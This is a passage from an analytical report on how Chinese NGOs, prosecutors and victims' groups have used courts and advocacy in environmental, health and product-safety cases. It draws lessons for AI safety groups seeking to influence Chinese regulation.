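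The city's intermediate court rejected all their claims in January 2017. The local government had taken back the land and started to treat it, and the court reasoned that this was already achieving the purpose of the lawsuit. It ordered the two groups to pay 1.89 million yuan in court fees. The fees were this high because Chinese courts charge roughly half a per cent on large money claims, and the clean-up in dispute would cost about 370 million yuan.

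The Jiangsu High Court overturned much of this in December 2018. It held the companies responsible for the pollution, told them to apologise in the national media, and made them pay each group about 230,000 yuan for lawyers and travel. It also cut the court fees to 200 yuan and charged them to the companies. But it did not make the companies pay for the clean-up, because the government had taken on the work.

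So the NGOs won on the question of responsibility but not on money. For nearly two years, any other group considering a large claim also had to weigh the risk of bankruptcy if it lost.

### The green peafowl and the dam

The second case was about harm that had not yet happened. A state-owned developer was building a dam on the upper Red River in Yunnan, and the reservoir would have flooded one of the last large habitats of the green peafowl. Fewer than 500 of the birds were thought to survive in China. Friends of Nature sued in 2017 to stop the project, arguing that the developer's environmental assessment had badly underestimated the danger to the peafowl and to a rare cycad, a palm-like plant.

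In March 2020 a court in Kunming ordered the developer to stop building under the existing assessment. It also banned the company from filling the reservoir or cutting down vegetation in the area it would flood. The court did not cancel the dam, but left the authorities to decide its future if the developer carried out a new assessment. Both sides appealed. Friends of Nature wanted a permanent end to the project, but the Yunnan High Court upheld the judgment in December 2020. A year later the Supreme People's Court made it a "guiding case", which lower courts are supposed to consult in similar disputes.

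Unlike the Nu River campaigners, who had needed a premier to suspend the dams they opposed, Friends of Nature won a court order, though government decisions also helped its case. In 2017 the environment ministry told the developer to reassess the project and not to fill the reservoir in the meantime, and in 2018 Yunnan placed most of the area inside an ecological protection zone. The court could rely on these decisions when it stopped a dam on which the developer had already spent heavily.

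This is the most encouraging of the three cases for people who worry about future AI risks, because a Chinese court acted before the damage occurred. But the judges had a compulsory assessment that they could fault. A court could fault the developer of a dangerous AI model in the same way only if the developer were also required to do an assessment.

### Wasted wind and solar power in Ningxia

Friends of Nature also sued the Ningxia subsidiary of State Grid, the main state-owned electricity network company. China's Renewable Energy Law requires grid companies to buy all the renewable power generated in their territory. According to Dialogue Earth, the subsidiary let 336 million kilowatt hours of wind and solar power go to waste in 2015 and the first half of 2016. Friends of Nature wanted the court to treat the failure to buy this power as environmental harm.

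After six years the case was still unresolved. Liu Jinmei of Friends of Nature said that Chinese environmental suits "still start with the concept of a tort", a civil wrong that causes harm or a significant risk of it. A factory that poisons a river fits that description more easily than wasted wind power, which involves generators, power lines, the grid company and its customers, and does harm through coal burned somewhere else. State Grid's subsidiary in neighbouring Gansu settled a similar suit in 2023 by promising to invest more than 900 million yuan in connecting renewable power.

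An AI case could be even harder than the Ningxia suit, which began with a clear legal duty to buy the power. If somebody used a chatbot to plan an attack, the developer could blame the attacker, the company that hosted the model, or whoever removed its safeguards.

### How prosecutors came to dominate

Procuratorates began bringing public-interest suits in a pilot programme in 2015 and gained the power nationwide in 2017. They soon brought far more cases than NGOs did. The Supreme People's Court's annual reports give the following breakdown of the environmental suits that courts accepted.

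| Type of suit | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Civil suits by NGOs | 65 | 179 |
| Separate civil suits by procuratorates | 113 | 312 |
| Suits by procuratorates against government agencies | 376 | 355 |
| Civil claims that procuratorates attached to criminal cases | 1,248 | 1,642 |

NGOs brought under 4 per cent of all public-interest suits in 2018 and about 7 per cent in 2019. In 2020 they brought 103, while prosecutors brought 3,454. But most of the prosecutors' cases were claims attached to a criminal trial, such as a demand that a man on trial for illegal fishing pay to restock the river. NGOs could bring only separate civil suits, and they brought more than a third of those in both 2018 and 2019.

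Prosecutors publish much larger totals because they count every file they open, and most never reach a judge. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports 1.22 million cases in all fields between July 2015 and September 2025. In the same period, prosecutors sent government agencies more than 868,000 "procuratorial suggestions", formal letters telling an agency to do its job. China Daily's *Administrative public interest litigation boosts eco-governance* (2026) reports that 47 per cent of cases since 2017, more than 600,000, concerned the environment. About 24,000 cases in the first eleven months of 2025 concerned food and drug safety, according to China Daily.

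Procuratorates have several advantages over NGOs. They pay no court fees, so a defeat like the one in Changzhou would cost them little. They can demand documents that an NGO would have to request and might never get. They find defendants and evidence through their own criminal work. They can also sue government agencies, which courts have usually not allowed NGOs to do.

Prosecutors also had a reason to want these cases. In 2018 a new anti-corruption body took over their power to investigate corrupt officials, a large source of their influence. Public-interest cases gave them another way to supervise the bureaucracy. NGOs did not gain money or staff in the same way, and few had lawyers who could run a case for years. Local officials have also called in NGO leaders and pressed them to drop suits against companies that matter to the local economy.

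### What changed in 2026

Article 58 stopped applying on 15 August 2026, when the Ecological and Environmental Code replaced the Environmental Protection Law. Article 147 of the code now sets the rules for NGO lawsuits. It keeps the registration and five-year conditions almost unchanged but allows only civil suits. Article 58 did not specify the type of suit, so NGOs had hoped that courts would one day let them use it to sue government agencies.

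The rules on evidence may be a bigger obstacle. Ge's *China's New Environmental Governance Framework and the Future of Public Interest Litigation* cites Article 1081, which requires a plaintiff to provide evidence of the pollution or destruction, the law it broke, the damage, and the cost of the losses and of restoration. Ge, who used to head the legal department at Friends of Nature, reads this as requiring plaintiffs to produce the evidence when they file the case. For polluted soil, the technical assessment alone may take years. A suit to prevent damage has no losses to price yet, and a new type of pollution may not break any existing rule.

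If courts apply the article that strictly, Friends of Nature might be unable to file the peafowl case today. Courts may be more flexible, since the code also provides for injunctions against environmental harm. Ge is hardly neutral, but AQLI's *With new environmental law, China expands its ‘war on pollution’* (2026) also cites observers who fear that the code weakens the public's ability to challenge government actions.

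Prosecutors, by contrast, got their own law. Xinhua's *China adopts law on procuratorial public-interest litigation, effective 2027* (2026) reports that the national legislature passed the Procuratorial Public Interest Litigation Law on 6 November 2026, effective 1 January 2027. Under it, prosecutors may question people, inspect sites, commission expert opinions and copy files, and those they investigate must cooperate. Prosecutors may not detain anyone or freeze assets.

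If an agency has failed in its duty, prosecutors must first send it a suggestion with a deadline. They sue only if a review after the deadline finds that the problem remains. Prosecutors also cannot open a civil case against a company if pressing the responsible agency would protect the public well enough.

The law does give NGOs a role. Before bringing a civil suit that another body could bring, prosecutors must notify such bodies or publish a notice for 30 days. If an NGO then sues, prosecutors close their own case and may support the NGO's. Anyone may also send prosecutors a tip, which they must handle promptly.

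### Stronger enforcement or fewer independent suits

Zhang Xueqiao, a deputy prosecutor-general, told China Daily that the prosecutor-led system gets government agencies to do their jobs rather than replacing them, and that more than 95 per cent of cases are resolved before they reach court. That would be a considerable achievement, since a letter is far cheaper than a trial and an idle environmental bureau may be the reason a factory can pollute. Prosecutors sued those bureaus 731 times in 2018 and 2019, something NGOs never had a reliable way to do.

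But these success rates come from the prosecutors themselves. Xinhua gives a "rectification response rate" of 98.5 per cent for their suggestions, which measures how often agencies responded and reported action, not how many rivers became cleaner. An agency can satisfy a prosecutor with a plan and a few photographs, especially when both answer to the same local party leadership.

Critics worry that prosecutors are displacing NGOs. The court figures only weakly support this, because NGO suits nearly tripled in 2019, two years after prosecutors gained their powers nationwide. The figures can't show whether NGOs would have filed even more suits without the prosecutors. Local governments have also become rival plaintiffs. They can negotiate compensation from polluters or sue them, and by July 2026 they had handled more than 70,400 such cases, according to China Daily's *New code set to bolster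 eco-rehabilitation efforts* (2026). The cases involved over 35.5 billion yuan in compensation, penalties and clean-up costs. Under court rules from 2019, if a government and an NGO sue over the same damage, the court hears the government's case first.

The greater loss would be in the variety of cases that reach court. Prosecutors can readily enforce a clear rule against a small polluter or a negligent bureau, but an NGO asked a court to stop a state-owned company's half-built dam, and to decide whether wasting wind power harms the environment. Such cases are rare, expensive and likely to fail, and a prosecutor whose superiors count resolved cases has little reason to start one. Prosecutors could take on more of them. *China steps up public interest litigation to boost green development* (Yang, 2026) reports that they opened about 44,000 cases in a year-long campaign on green development.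 But they chose those cases within a programme set by their own leadership. On balance, prosecutors have probably strengthened routine enforcement, while the new code threatens the unusual suits that only NGOs have been willing to bring.

### An official association against Baidu

Official consumer associations have sued less often, but their targets have included large technology companies. In 2017 the Jiangsu consumer council examined the permissions popular phone apps requested. It found that two apps from Baidu, China's largest search company, sought access to users' text messages, contacts, location and calls without properly explaining why. The council called Baidu in for talks, considered its proposed changes inadequate, and sued in December.

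A court in Nanjing accepted the case in January 2018. Baidu denied that its apps could listen to phone calls, but it changed how the apps asked for permissions, and the council withdrew the suit in March. An association in Shanghai had used the same method in 2015. It sued the phone makers Samsung and Oppo over apps that buyers could not remove, and dropped the cases once the companies made changes.

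Within about three months of suing, the Jiangsu council had persuaded Baidu, one of China's most powerful technology companies, to change products with a huge number of users. No judge had to decide whether Baidu had broken the law, so the company avoided an adverse ruling, but other app makers had no precedent to follow. An independent group with the same evidence could have published it or passed it to the council, but could not have sued.

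### Which model AI would probably follow

China has no general AI law. The State Council's 2026 legislative plan calls for faster work on one, but the legislature's plan provides only for research and drafting, with a review "depending on circumstances", according to Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026). Two state media articles in April argued that the time was not right for a unified law.

Legal scholars have meanwhile written their own versions, which have no official standing. A team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published the third version of its draft in March 2025. It would license high-risk uses of AI and, in Article 70, protect whistleblowers who report serious dangers or breaches of the law, including deliberate distortion of safety test results. Companies would need internal reporting systems, central government departments would open their own channels, and anyone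 who retaliated would face penalties. In its newsletter, AI Safety in China, Concordia AI considered the whistleblower protections the draft's most notable addition on governance.

Scholars at the China University of Political Science and Law have written a draft of similar length, about 30 pages. In April 2026 a group at Nanjing University proposed a 13-page "basic law" that leaves most details to later regulations. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the Nanjing draft would ban some uses, define high-risk activities and give rights to people affected by AI. A fourth draft came from Zhejiang University in October. In Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026), scholars say this draft would protect users while responding to companies' complaints about duplicated rules, too many advance procedures and the burden on small firms.

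The newsletter's summaries of the Academy of Social Sciences and Nanjing drafts do not mention any new right for NGOs to sue. Rights for affected people help those whom a system has already wronged, but would not let a safety group challenge a model that might help cause an epidemic.

If lawmakers add public-interest suits to an AI law, they seem most likely to follow the personal information model. The internet regulator already oversees personal data and generative AI, and Article 70 of the Personal Information Protection Law lets it decide which organisations may sue. The environmental model would open the courts to any group that met fixed conditions, and lawmakers have just made that model more restrictive.

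Even the environmental model would let Concordia AI sue only if it is a social organisation registered at the right level and with a long enough record. Under the personal information model, the regulator would have to choose it, and might prefer a consumer association or one of the state institutes in CnAISDA.

The right to sue could also reduce Concordia AI's access. A company might be less willing than DeepSeek was to commission tests from an evaluator that could later sue it.

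### Helping with other people's cases

An AI safety group can still give evidence to those who can sue. The new law for prosecutors does not name AI, and its list of fields has no general category for new risks. Some AI harms fit the list anyway. A chatbot that endangers children could fall under the protection of minors, a cloned voice used in a scam under telecom fraud, and misuse of training data under personal information. But a model that gives expert help with a biological weapon does not obviously fit any of these fields.

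If a case fits, a group could send prosecutors its test results and ask for a hearing. If prosecutors open an investigation, they can demand internal records that outside testers never see, but they would still need to identify a breach of the law.

The same tests could also be used in private lawsuits. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued 24 points of guidance on AI disputes under existing law. Unless a law sets a stricter standard, a victim has to show that the developer or user was at fault. To decide this, judges should consider what the company did to prevent the harm and what was technically possible. A comparison of several companies' models could help show what was possible. If most of the models refused a dangerous request and the defendant's did not, the defendant would find it harder to argue that nobody could have prevented the harm.

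## Health and product-safety groups: experts, service providers and victims

An AI safety group probably runs little risk if it gives its test results to the lawyer of one person harmed by a chatbot. It would run a much greater risk by helping hundreds of such people find each other. Chinese health and product-safety groups have faced this difference in risk for more than two decades. Experts tell officials about a danger, and service providers do work that officials want done, such as persuading drug users to take an HIV test. Victims want compensation, an apology or the punishment of whoever harmed them. The party-state has mostly tolerated experts and service providers, but it has been much harsher towards victims who organise, even when it agreed with them about the danger.

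### A leaked report on infected blood

In the 1990s, blood collectors in Henan province, some of them at government-sponsored clinics, bought plasma from poor farmers. They pooled the blood of many sellers, removed the plasma and injected the rest back into the sellers so that the farmers could sell again sooner. One seller with HIV could therefore infect everyone in the pool. The Advocate (2003), an American magazine, reported that as many as a million people in the province had caught the virus. Nobody knows the true number, partly because local officials hid the epidemic from investors and their superiors.

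Wan Yanhai, a doctor, lost his job at the health ministry in 1994 and founded an AIDS group the same year. In July 2002 the authorities banned the group and closed its office, four days after the United Nations criticised China's response to AIDS. Early in August somebody anonymously sent Wan a secret government report that documented 170 deaths, and he forwarded it to an email list. He disappeared on 24 August and spent 26 days in detention. According to CMAJ, a Canadian medical journal, he then told the BBC that he accepted the charge of leaking classified documents and had learned a "good lesson". Xinhua stressed that he had sent the documents to people, media and websites overseas, according to the American press freedom group CPJ (2002).

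Less than a month after his release, Wan announced that he had registered an HIV service organisation with the government, as Fridae's *chinese activist registers HIV/AIDS organisation* (2002) reported. Officials had just accused him of leaking state secrets, so they apparently objected much less to his work with patients than to his evidence of what the government had done, though they may have allowed the registration to quieten his foreign supporters.

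Ma Shiwen, a government health official, was no better protected. Police arrested him in August 2003 for giving an AIDS group a report on the Henan epidemic. They released him without trial in October, shortly before the American health secretary visited China.

### The Global Fund and the service groups

By then China's leaders had begun to treat AIDS as urgent. The respiratory disease SARS had spread through the country earlier in 2003, after officials concealed the first cases, and a new president and premier had just taken office. *Securitizing HIV/AIDS* (Lo 2018) argues that the United Nations also influenced this change. In 2000 the Security Council had declared AIDS a threat to stability and security, and from 2003 Chinese leaders used similar language.

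Officials also struggled to reach sex workers, drug users and gay men, who avoided government clinics because they feared arrest or humiliation. Groups run by members of these communities could reach them, and a foreign donor was willing to pay.

The donor was the Geneva-based Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. It rejected two Chinese AIDS proposals in 2002 and accepted a third in 2003. The first was rejected partly because it left out measures such as methadone treatment for drug users. *The Global Fund's China Legacy* (Huang and Jia, 2014) reports that by 2012 the Fund had paid China more than $805 million for work on the three diseases. The Fund set aside a share of most AIDS grants for non-governmental groups. The share was 20 per cent in the early grants and 100 per cent in a later grant meant to mobilise civil society.

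It also required a national committee that included groups and patients as well as officials. In April 2006 AIDS groups elected their own representative to the committee. Huang and Jia write that Beijing had never before let people outside the party organise an independent national election.

The number of AIDS groups grew quickly. A directory that Lo cites listed 52 before 2003 and more than 600 in 2010, and Huang and Jia report 967 for 2012. Officials counted only about 400 grassroots groups at the end of 2009, so the totals depend heavily on which groups were counted.

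Many of the new groups existed mainly to collect the money. A member of a patients' group told Lo that local disease control centres recruited patients to found NGOs, applied for grants in the NGOs' names and controlled the funds. One NGO leader told Huang and Jia that the Global Fund's biggest legacy in China was "numerous genuine and fake NGOs". The real groups also competed for grants and accused each other of misconduct, which made it easier for officials to play them off against one another.

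### The freeze of 2011

The Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC), a government agency, received the Global Fund's grants and passed them down through its local branches. In May 2010 an NGO leader wrote to the Fund to complain that groups were getting less than their required share. The Fund sent officials, commissioned an outside assessment and stopped AIDS payments late that year. In May 2011 it froze almost all its grants to China, citing weak financial controls and the treatment of NGOs.

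Accounts differ on how much the groups should have received. Huang and Jia say the requirement was 20 per cent. A Shanghai official told Lo it was 25 to 30 per cent, while Lo writes that China had pledged 35 per cent of a $283 million grant and paid out less than 11 per cent. China CDC fell short of all these figures.

The freeze led the health minister, Chen Zhu, to set up 16 supervisory teams and hold two special meetings with civil society representatives. By the time the Global Fund resumed payments in August, the government had agreed to give community groups 25 per cent of the HIV grant and to find a separate body to manage that money. *Global Fund to Resume Disbursements for Grants to China* (Garmaise, 2011) quotes a senior official, Hao Yang, who said no Chinese NGO working on HIV was able to manage the money. His claim was self-serving, but it may have been right, because officials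 had kept most of these groups unregistered and short of money.

The victory did not last. For *Development assistance, donor–recipient dynamic, and domestic policy*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 people who knew the programme, and some said the government had felt humiliated. Later reviews found no significant misuse of funds, but did find that China CDC had broken the rules for selecting community groups. In November 2011 the Global Fund's board, under pressure from donors to stop subsidising a country as rich as China, made it ineligible for further renewals. The Chinese government then turned down about $250 million in transitional funding. One foreign NGO employee told Lo that the number of AIDS groups fell from about 1,000 to 500 between 2013 and 2014.

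The groups had used a foreign funder to overrule a Chinese agency, and once the funder left they had nobody else to appeal to.

### The state as the buyer

In 2015 the government set up its own fund to pay groups for HIV work. It borrowed a method that health officials had already tried in Jiangsu province. *The Increased Effectiveness of HIV Preventive Intervention* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) reports that community groups there received $10 for each gay or bisexual man they got tested and $82 for each new diagnosis.

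*Role of social organization engagement in high-risk groups intervention against HIV/AIDS* (Leng, Sha and colleagues, 2022) tracks the new fund's prevention work from 2016 to 2020. Over that period, the number of groups the fund supported rose from 441 to 532, and its annual spending on them rose from $3.98 million to $10.58 million, or roughly $20,000 per group in 2020. About 60 per cent of the groups were still unregistered, so the state was openly paying hundreds of organisations that its own rules did not recognise.

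The China AIDS Fund for Non-Governmental Organizations sets out its current terms in its guide for applicants, *2025-2026年社会组织参与艾滋病防治基金干预关怀项目申请指南* (2024). A group can earn up to 100 yuan for each person who takes a test, and up to another 100 yuan if that person tests negative and returns after six months. It gets up to 180 yuan more when a newly diagnosed person starts treatment within 30 days. It gets up to 230 yuan for following up a patient for a year, which requires contact every quarter and at least two meetings in person.

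The guide also limits how groups can grow. They must work in the area where they are registered, and the local disease control centre checks each application before sending it to the province. An unregistered group has to apply with a host body, which supervises it, handles its money and may take up to 15 per cent of the budget. A host should normally take on no more than five groups.

These groups do useful work. Leng and colleagues count 46,256 new diagnoses over the five years, and by 2020 more than nine in ten of the people diagnosed went on to treatment. Some of the researchers work at the association that runs the fund, but the figures are plausible, since a group that earns money for each test has an incentive to find people to test.

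The payments don't cover most of what the earlier activists did. An interviewee told Lo that officials at a 2011 meeting said plainly that they would work with groups that delivered services, but not with those that worked on human rights or gender. Huang and colleagues found that most surviving groups had become "passive helpers" of the local authorities, though a few provinces gave them broader support. The fund's guide lists legal aid only as one of several kinds of help a group can give an individual patient, and it includes no payment for changing a policy.

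### Hepatitis B and the raid on Yirenping

Carriers of hepatitis B tried to change policy through the courts. China had roughly 90 million carriers in the mid-2000s, and employers and government offices used blood tests to turn them away. The virus spreads through blood, sex and childbirth, so working alongside a carrier in an office is not dangerous.

Lu Jun co-founded Beijing Yirenping, an anti-discrimination group, in 2006. It found people who had lost a job or an offer because of a test, helped them sue, and brought in journalists. Carriers sued in their own names, so Yirenping did not need the special standing that public-interest litigation requires. *Meet Lu Jun, One of China's Most Wanted Social Activists*, a profile, credits him with helping win millions of dollars in settlements for carriers and other groups, and with pioneering protests staged as stunts. The group had an office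 in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan, that handled much of the employment litigation, and its staff had close links to the country's most popular website for carriers.

The rules changed in favour of hepatitis B carriers three times. In 2005 the government stopped barring carriers from the civil service, and in 2008 new employment regulations restricted testing and discrimination by employers. In 2010 three ministries removed tests for the virus from the medical examinations for schools and jobs. The first change came before Yirenping existed and was partly due to earlier action by carriers such as Zhang Xianzhu, who sued a city personnel office in Anhui province in 2003. Yirenping was active before the other two changes and probably helped to bring them about, but no study has separated its influence from that of doctors, legislators and the large number of carriers.

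Many employers ignored the new rules. One man interviewed for *More than a virus*, a study of carriers' lives, said he had taken a job in a small factory because large ones still ran health checks, which he might need a bribe to pass. *The experience of discrimination of individuals living with chronic hepatitis B*, a survey in four provinces, found that more than 40 per cent of patients had never heard of the 2010 notice. Over 60 per cent said they would keep silent if a company dismissed them for the infection. Fewer than one in ten knew of any organisation that could help, which suggests that a small group's publicity could reach few of them.

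On 24 March 2015, about 20 police officers entered Yirenping's Beijing office before dawn. They took computers, receipts and contact lists, according to *Chinese police raid office of prominent NGO* (Wee, 2015). Lu told the Associated Press that the raid was a response to Yirenping's campaign for five feminists whom police had detained shortly before International Women's Day (Fox News, 2015).

In April a foreign ministry spokesman said Yirenping had allegedly broken the law and would be punished. In *Response to China’s Ministry of Foreign Affairs Accusation against Yirenping* (2015), Beijing Yirenping Center drily welcomed the statement as an improvement on a break-in. On 12 June police detained Guo Bin, a former director of the Zhengzhou office, and his former colleague Yang Zhanqing on the stated suspicion of "illegal business operations". Both had already moved to other work. Amnesty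 International's *Activists remain in detention in China* (2015) attributes their detention solely to their connection with Yirenping.

The timing supports Lu's explanation. Officials had tolerated hepatitis lawsuits for nearly nine years and had conceded much of what the carriers wanted. Police acted during the wider arrests of 2015, when the group used its contacts and media skills on behalf of political detainees.

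### Tobacco control

Tobacco-control experts have faced much less danger than Yirenping but have also had less success with national rules. Smoking kills more than a million people a year in mainland China. The state owns the cigarette industry, and the industry's regulator, the State Tobacco Monopoly Administration, is in practice the same organisation as the national tobacco company. The government took in 388 billion yuan from cigarettes in 2007, about 7.6 per cent of its revenue, according to *The Role of Cities in Reducing Smoking in China*.

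The experts can cite the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, which China ratified in 2005 and which obliges it to protect people from smoke in indoor workplaces, indoor public places and public transport. The Chinese Association on Tobacco Control, a government-organised NGO, and a few independent research centres have measured smoke in restaurants, surveyed smokers and commented on draft laws. They frame their work cooperatively, as environmental groups do, and have doctors' authority behind them.

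Foreign donors paid for much of this work. Bloomberg Philanthropies made China a priority country for its tobacco programme, and the Gates Foundation funded projects in Chinese cities through Emory University in the United States. Chinese donors had little reason to fund a campaign against a state monopoly, and tobacco companies were giving money to schools and other good causes. Tobacco sponsorship fell after the Charity Law of 2016 banned it, but *Improving legislation is a necessity* found that it was rising again by 2018, partly because of gaps in the ban.

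The experts' best-known success was Beijing's ban on smoking in all indoor public places and workplaces and on public transport, which took effect on 1 June 2015. Smokers faced fines of up to 200 yuan and venues up to 10,000 yuan. The city's legislature passed the ban, so supporters did not need the tobacco administration's consent.

Tobacco-control groups did need support from the ministries to get a national rule. In 2014 the State Council's legislative office published draft national regulations for smoke-free public places. *Subnational smoke-free laws in China* reports that the draft stalled because ministries objected, chiefly the tobacco administration. Foreign funders could pay for surveys and training, but they had no say in the dispute between ministries.

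China still had no comprehensive national smoke-free law when *A comparative analysis of smoke-free regulations in 23 Chinese cities, 2015–2022* appeared in July 2026. Cities had filled part of the gap. Some passed dedicated tobacco-control rules, while others added smoking clauses to regulations on public hygiene or "civilised" behaviour. The country had about 300 million smokers, who smoked nearly 40 per cent of the world's cigarettes.

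The tobacco-control experts had strong evidence, a treaty, foreign funding and supporters in the health ministry. Officials let them publish and attend meetings, but the national government declined their main request for two decades.

### Contaminated milk

In September 2008 a Shanghai newspaper reported that 14 infants in Gansu province had kidney stones after drinking one brand of formula. Suppliers had added melamine, a nitrogen-rich industrial chemical, to make diluted milk look normal on the standard protein test, which measures nitrogen. The formula came from the company Sanlu, but investigators later found melamine in the products of 22 manufacturers. Companies had apparently received complaints as early as December 2007, according to *The Melamine Incident*, and the first child had died on 1 May. *Mediating Roles of Perceived Quality and Perceived Behaviour Control*, a later study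 of formula buyers, reports that the authorities eventually counted 294,000 children with urinary stones, of whom 51,900 had been hospitalised and at least six had died.

One of the sick children was the three-year-old son of Zhao Lianhai, a Beijing resident who had worked for a newspaper published by the national product-quality regulator. Zhao set up an online forum that let parents share information and connected families in different provinces who had no other way to find each other. He also pushed for more compensation than the official scheme offered.

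Police arrested Zhao Lianhai on 13 November 2009. A year later a district court in Beijing sentenced him to two and a half years in prison for "provoking an incident", a vague provision that other courts have also used against environmental petitioners. His lawyer, Li Fangping, told CBS News that Zhao had done no more than "what regular citizens would do to defend their rights". Amnesty International's *Activist released on medical parole* (2011) reports that the authorities released him on 28 December 2010. According to the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Authorities Release Prominent Tainted Milk Activist, Zhao Lianhai, on Medical Parole* (2011), a blog post in his name confirmed the parole and said he had admitted guilt, though nobody could be sure he had written it freely.

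The government had meanwhile accepted most of what the parents said about milk. The legislature passed a Food Safety Law in February 2009, nine months before Zhao's arrest, and tightened it in 2015. A court sentenced Sanlu's former chairwoman to life in prison. In the month police arrested Zhao, the state executed two men for their part in the contamination.

Officials also had an economic reason to want the scandal forgotten. Chinese milk production grew by about 2.3 million tonnes a year until 2008, then stagnated for a decade. *Has China's dairy market recovered from the 2008 melamine scandal?* (Wang, Murphy and Zou, 2026) identifies the scandal as very likely the main cause. Dairy imports rose from 3.15 million tonnes in 2008 to 16.47 million in 2018. A national forum of angry parents would make it harder to win customers back. The parents were also asking who had known about the poison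 and when, and some of the answers would have implicated officials.

### Cases that do not fit

In many of these cases, the state tolerated service and expertise but suppressed organised victims and national networks, though several others don't fit this pattern.

Police detained Wan and Ma, both experts, for circulating an accurate government report. Liu Shu, the environmentalist who tested soil in Hunan, was in a similar position. Their evidence implicated the authorities, whereas a study of smoke in restaurants mostly reflects badly on the restaurants.

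National networks have sometimes operated openly too. In 2011 Wang Long led a network of more than 130 groups across China that helped people with HIV, and he spoke to the foreign press. The network was useful to officials then because a foreign donor was demanding proof that they worked with civil society, whereas Zhao's group of parents was of no comparable use to them. Associated Press' *Global Fund lifts China grant freeze* (2011) quotes Wang saying that the dispute with the donor had made the government "value the contribution of civil society groups".

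Yirenping also fits the rule poorly, since it organised people with a grievance in several provinces from 2006 to 2015. The authorities harassed it but let it win. Timing must be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because Zhao went to prison in an otherwise fairly open period. It may also have helped that a carrier who sued a private employer was blaming somebody other than the state.

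A group's subject still matters, whatever its role. Human Rights Watch (2026) describes how restrictions on LGBT groups have grown since 2015, after a period in which Sun Yat-sen University in Guangdong had even registered a student club, which was hardly a victims' group. Yet in 2020 the state's AIDS fund was paying 311 groups to work with men who have sex with men. Some of the same people could meet with official money for HIV testing but had trouble meeting for other purposes.

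A group's role is therefore a useful first guess at how the authorities will treat it. The guess improves if one also considers whom the group's evidence blames and whether any official currently needs the group. Even then, it rests on a small and skewed sample, because journalists and human rights organisations write about arrests, while almost nobody records the victims' groups that met quietly for a few years and dissolved.

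### Evaluators, chatbot users and displaced workers

Concordia AI and the university laboratories that test models look most like the tobacco experts, and when DeepSeek pays for a test, Concordia AI is also a service provider. Both positions are fairly safe, but funders can narrow a service provider's work. The fund pays AIDS groups for tests, so they test people, and work that isn't paid for tends to disappear. If Chinese regulators or companies start buying AI evaluations in bulk, they will decide which dangers groups are paid to test for. A group that wants to keep studying loss of control would need some income from other sources.

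Evaluators also need to be careful with unpublished government documents. The accuracy of Wan's report did not help him. A group that received an unpublished government assessment of a dangerous model would be in the same position, particularly if it shared the assessment with foreign colleagues, as AI safety researchers often do with material that interests them. Running its own tests on a public model would be much safer.

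People harmed by AI products would resemble the milk parents. If a companion chatbot encouraged children in several provinces to hurt themselves, their parents could find each other online within days and would want to know why regulators had approved it. The government has already banned AI partners for minors, and it might well respond with stricter rules, as it did with milk, but these would not protect the parent who ran the group chat from punishment.

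An AI safety group could still help such families through individual cases, as Yirenping did. Each family can sue in its own name, and the group could give its comparisons of models to any lawyer who asked. The group would face a higher level of risk if it kept a list of the families, invited them to a meeting or spoke for them all. This division of labour is uncomfortable because the families would bear most of the danger while the experts kept their access.

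Workers who lose their jobs to automation are an even more dangerous group for an NGO to work with. The party permits only one trade union organisation, which it controls, and if displaced workers in several cities coordinated their complaints, they would look to the police like an independent union. A research group can publish estimates of job losses without getting involved with the workers. Most frontier AI safety groups would probably not work on job losses anyway, because they focus on other risks.

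Those other risks have so far produced few identifiable victims in China, and models escaping human control have produced none. This makes the subject easier to discuss, because officials have no petitioners to worry about. But experts who warn of a future disaster have to persuade officials by argument alone, without the pressure that 294,000 sick children put on the legislature in 2009.

Tobacco is the best guide to how that argument might go when it threatens an industry the state wants to grow. The industry ministry promotes AI, guides the alliance through which companies make safety promises, and oversees an institute that tests models, so it has a milder version of the tobacco administration's conflict of interest. AI safety groups have some advantages over the tobacco experts. Leading AI companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are private, other agencies have power over them, and the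 party fears AI as a threat to its own security, as it never has cigarettes. But better tests of AI models are unlikely to settle the argument by themselves, since even extremely strong evidence that smoking kills has not been enough to produce a national smoke-free law.

Beijing's smoking ban suggests that AI safety groups could also seek rules from city governments. China's leading developers are concentrated in a handful of cities, so one city's testing requirement could affect models used all over the country. But because these developers serve users nationwide, a mayor would worry about losing them to a rival city, which was not a concern with restaurants. A local rule on how schools and hospitals use AI would be easier to win, but it would not affect the training of the most capable models.

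## Foreign money and the Overseas NGO Law

Foreign donors paid for many of China's AIDS groups and tobacco surveys, and they mattered as much to the first environmental groups. In the 1990s China had few rich people and even fewer foundations, and a small unregistered group had no lawful way to ask the public for money. The Ford Foundation, which opened an office in Beijing in 1988, was among the first American donors to fund environmental groups. Other foundations and some embassies later supported groups such as Global Village of Beijing and Wang Canfa's legal centre for pollution victims.

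There are few good figures on how much of these groups' income came from abroad, but the All-China Environment Federation's 2005 survey found that most had little money. About three quarters of environmental organisations had no steady source of funds, and more than 80 per cent had raised less than 50,000 yuan (about $6,000) that year. One modest foreign grant could therefore make up most of a group's budget.

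Little foreign money reached grassroots groups, though. In *Organizational Homophily in International Grantmaking* (2011), Anthony Spires, the sociologist who studied unregistered groups in Guangdong, found that American foundations made more than $400 million in grants to China between 2002 and 2009. About 86 per cent went to universities, government agencies and government-organised NGOs, and less than 6 per cent to grassroots groups. Grassroots groups in every field, from AIDS to rivers, therefore shared roughly $3 million a year.

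The sums were small, but they paid for salaries, rent and lawyers, which Chinese donors rarely covered. Foreign funding also made the groups easy to attack. Supporters of the Nu River dams called river protection a Western plot, and officials had seen in the Global Fund dispute that a foreign donor could side with a Chinese group against a ministry.

### What the law requires

The Overseas NGO Law has governed foreign non-profits in mainland China since 1 January 2017. According to NPC Observer's *Foreign NGO Law*, the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, was its main drafter, and the legislature's standing committee passed it by 147 votes to one, with one abstention. Before the law, most foreign groups had registered as companies or not at all.

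In its official English text, the law covers "foundations, social groups, think tanks" and other non-profits legally established overseas, which in practice includes Hong Kong. *Overseas NGO Law FAQs* (2016) notes that this includes trade associations and sports bodies as well as charities, and that even paying one Chinese individual for a project could fall under the law.

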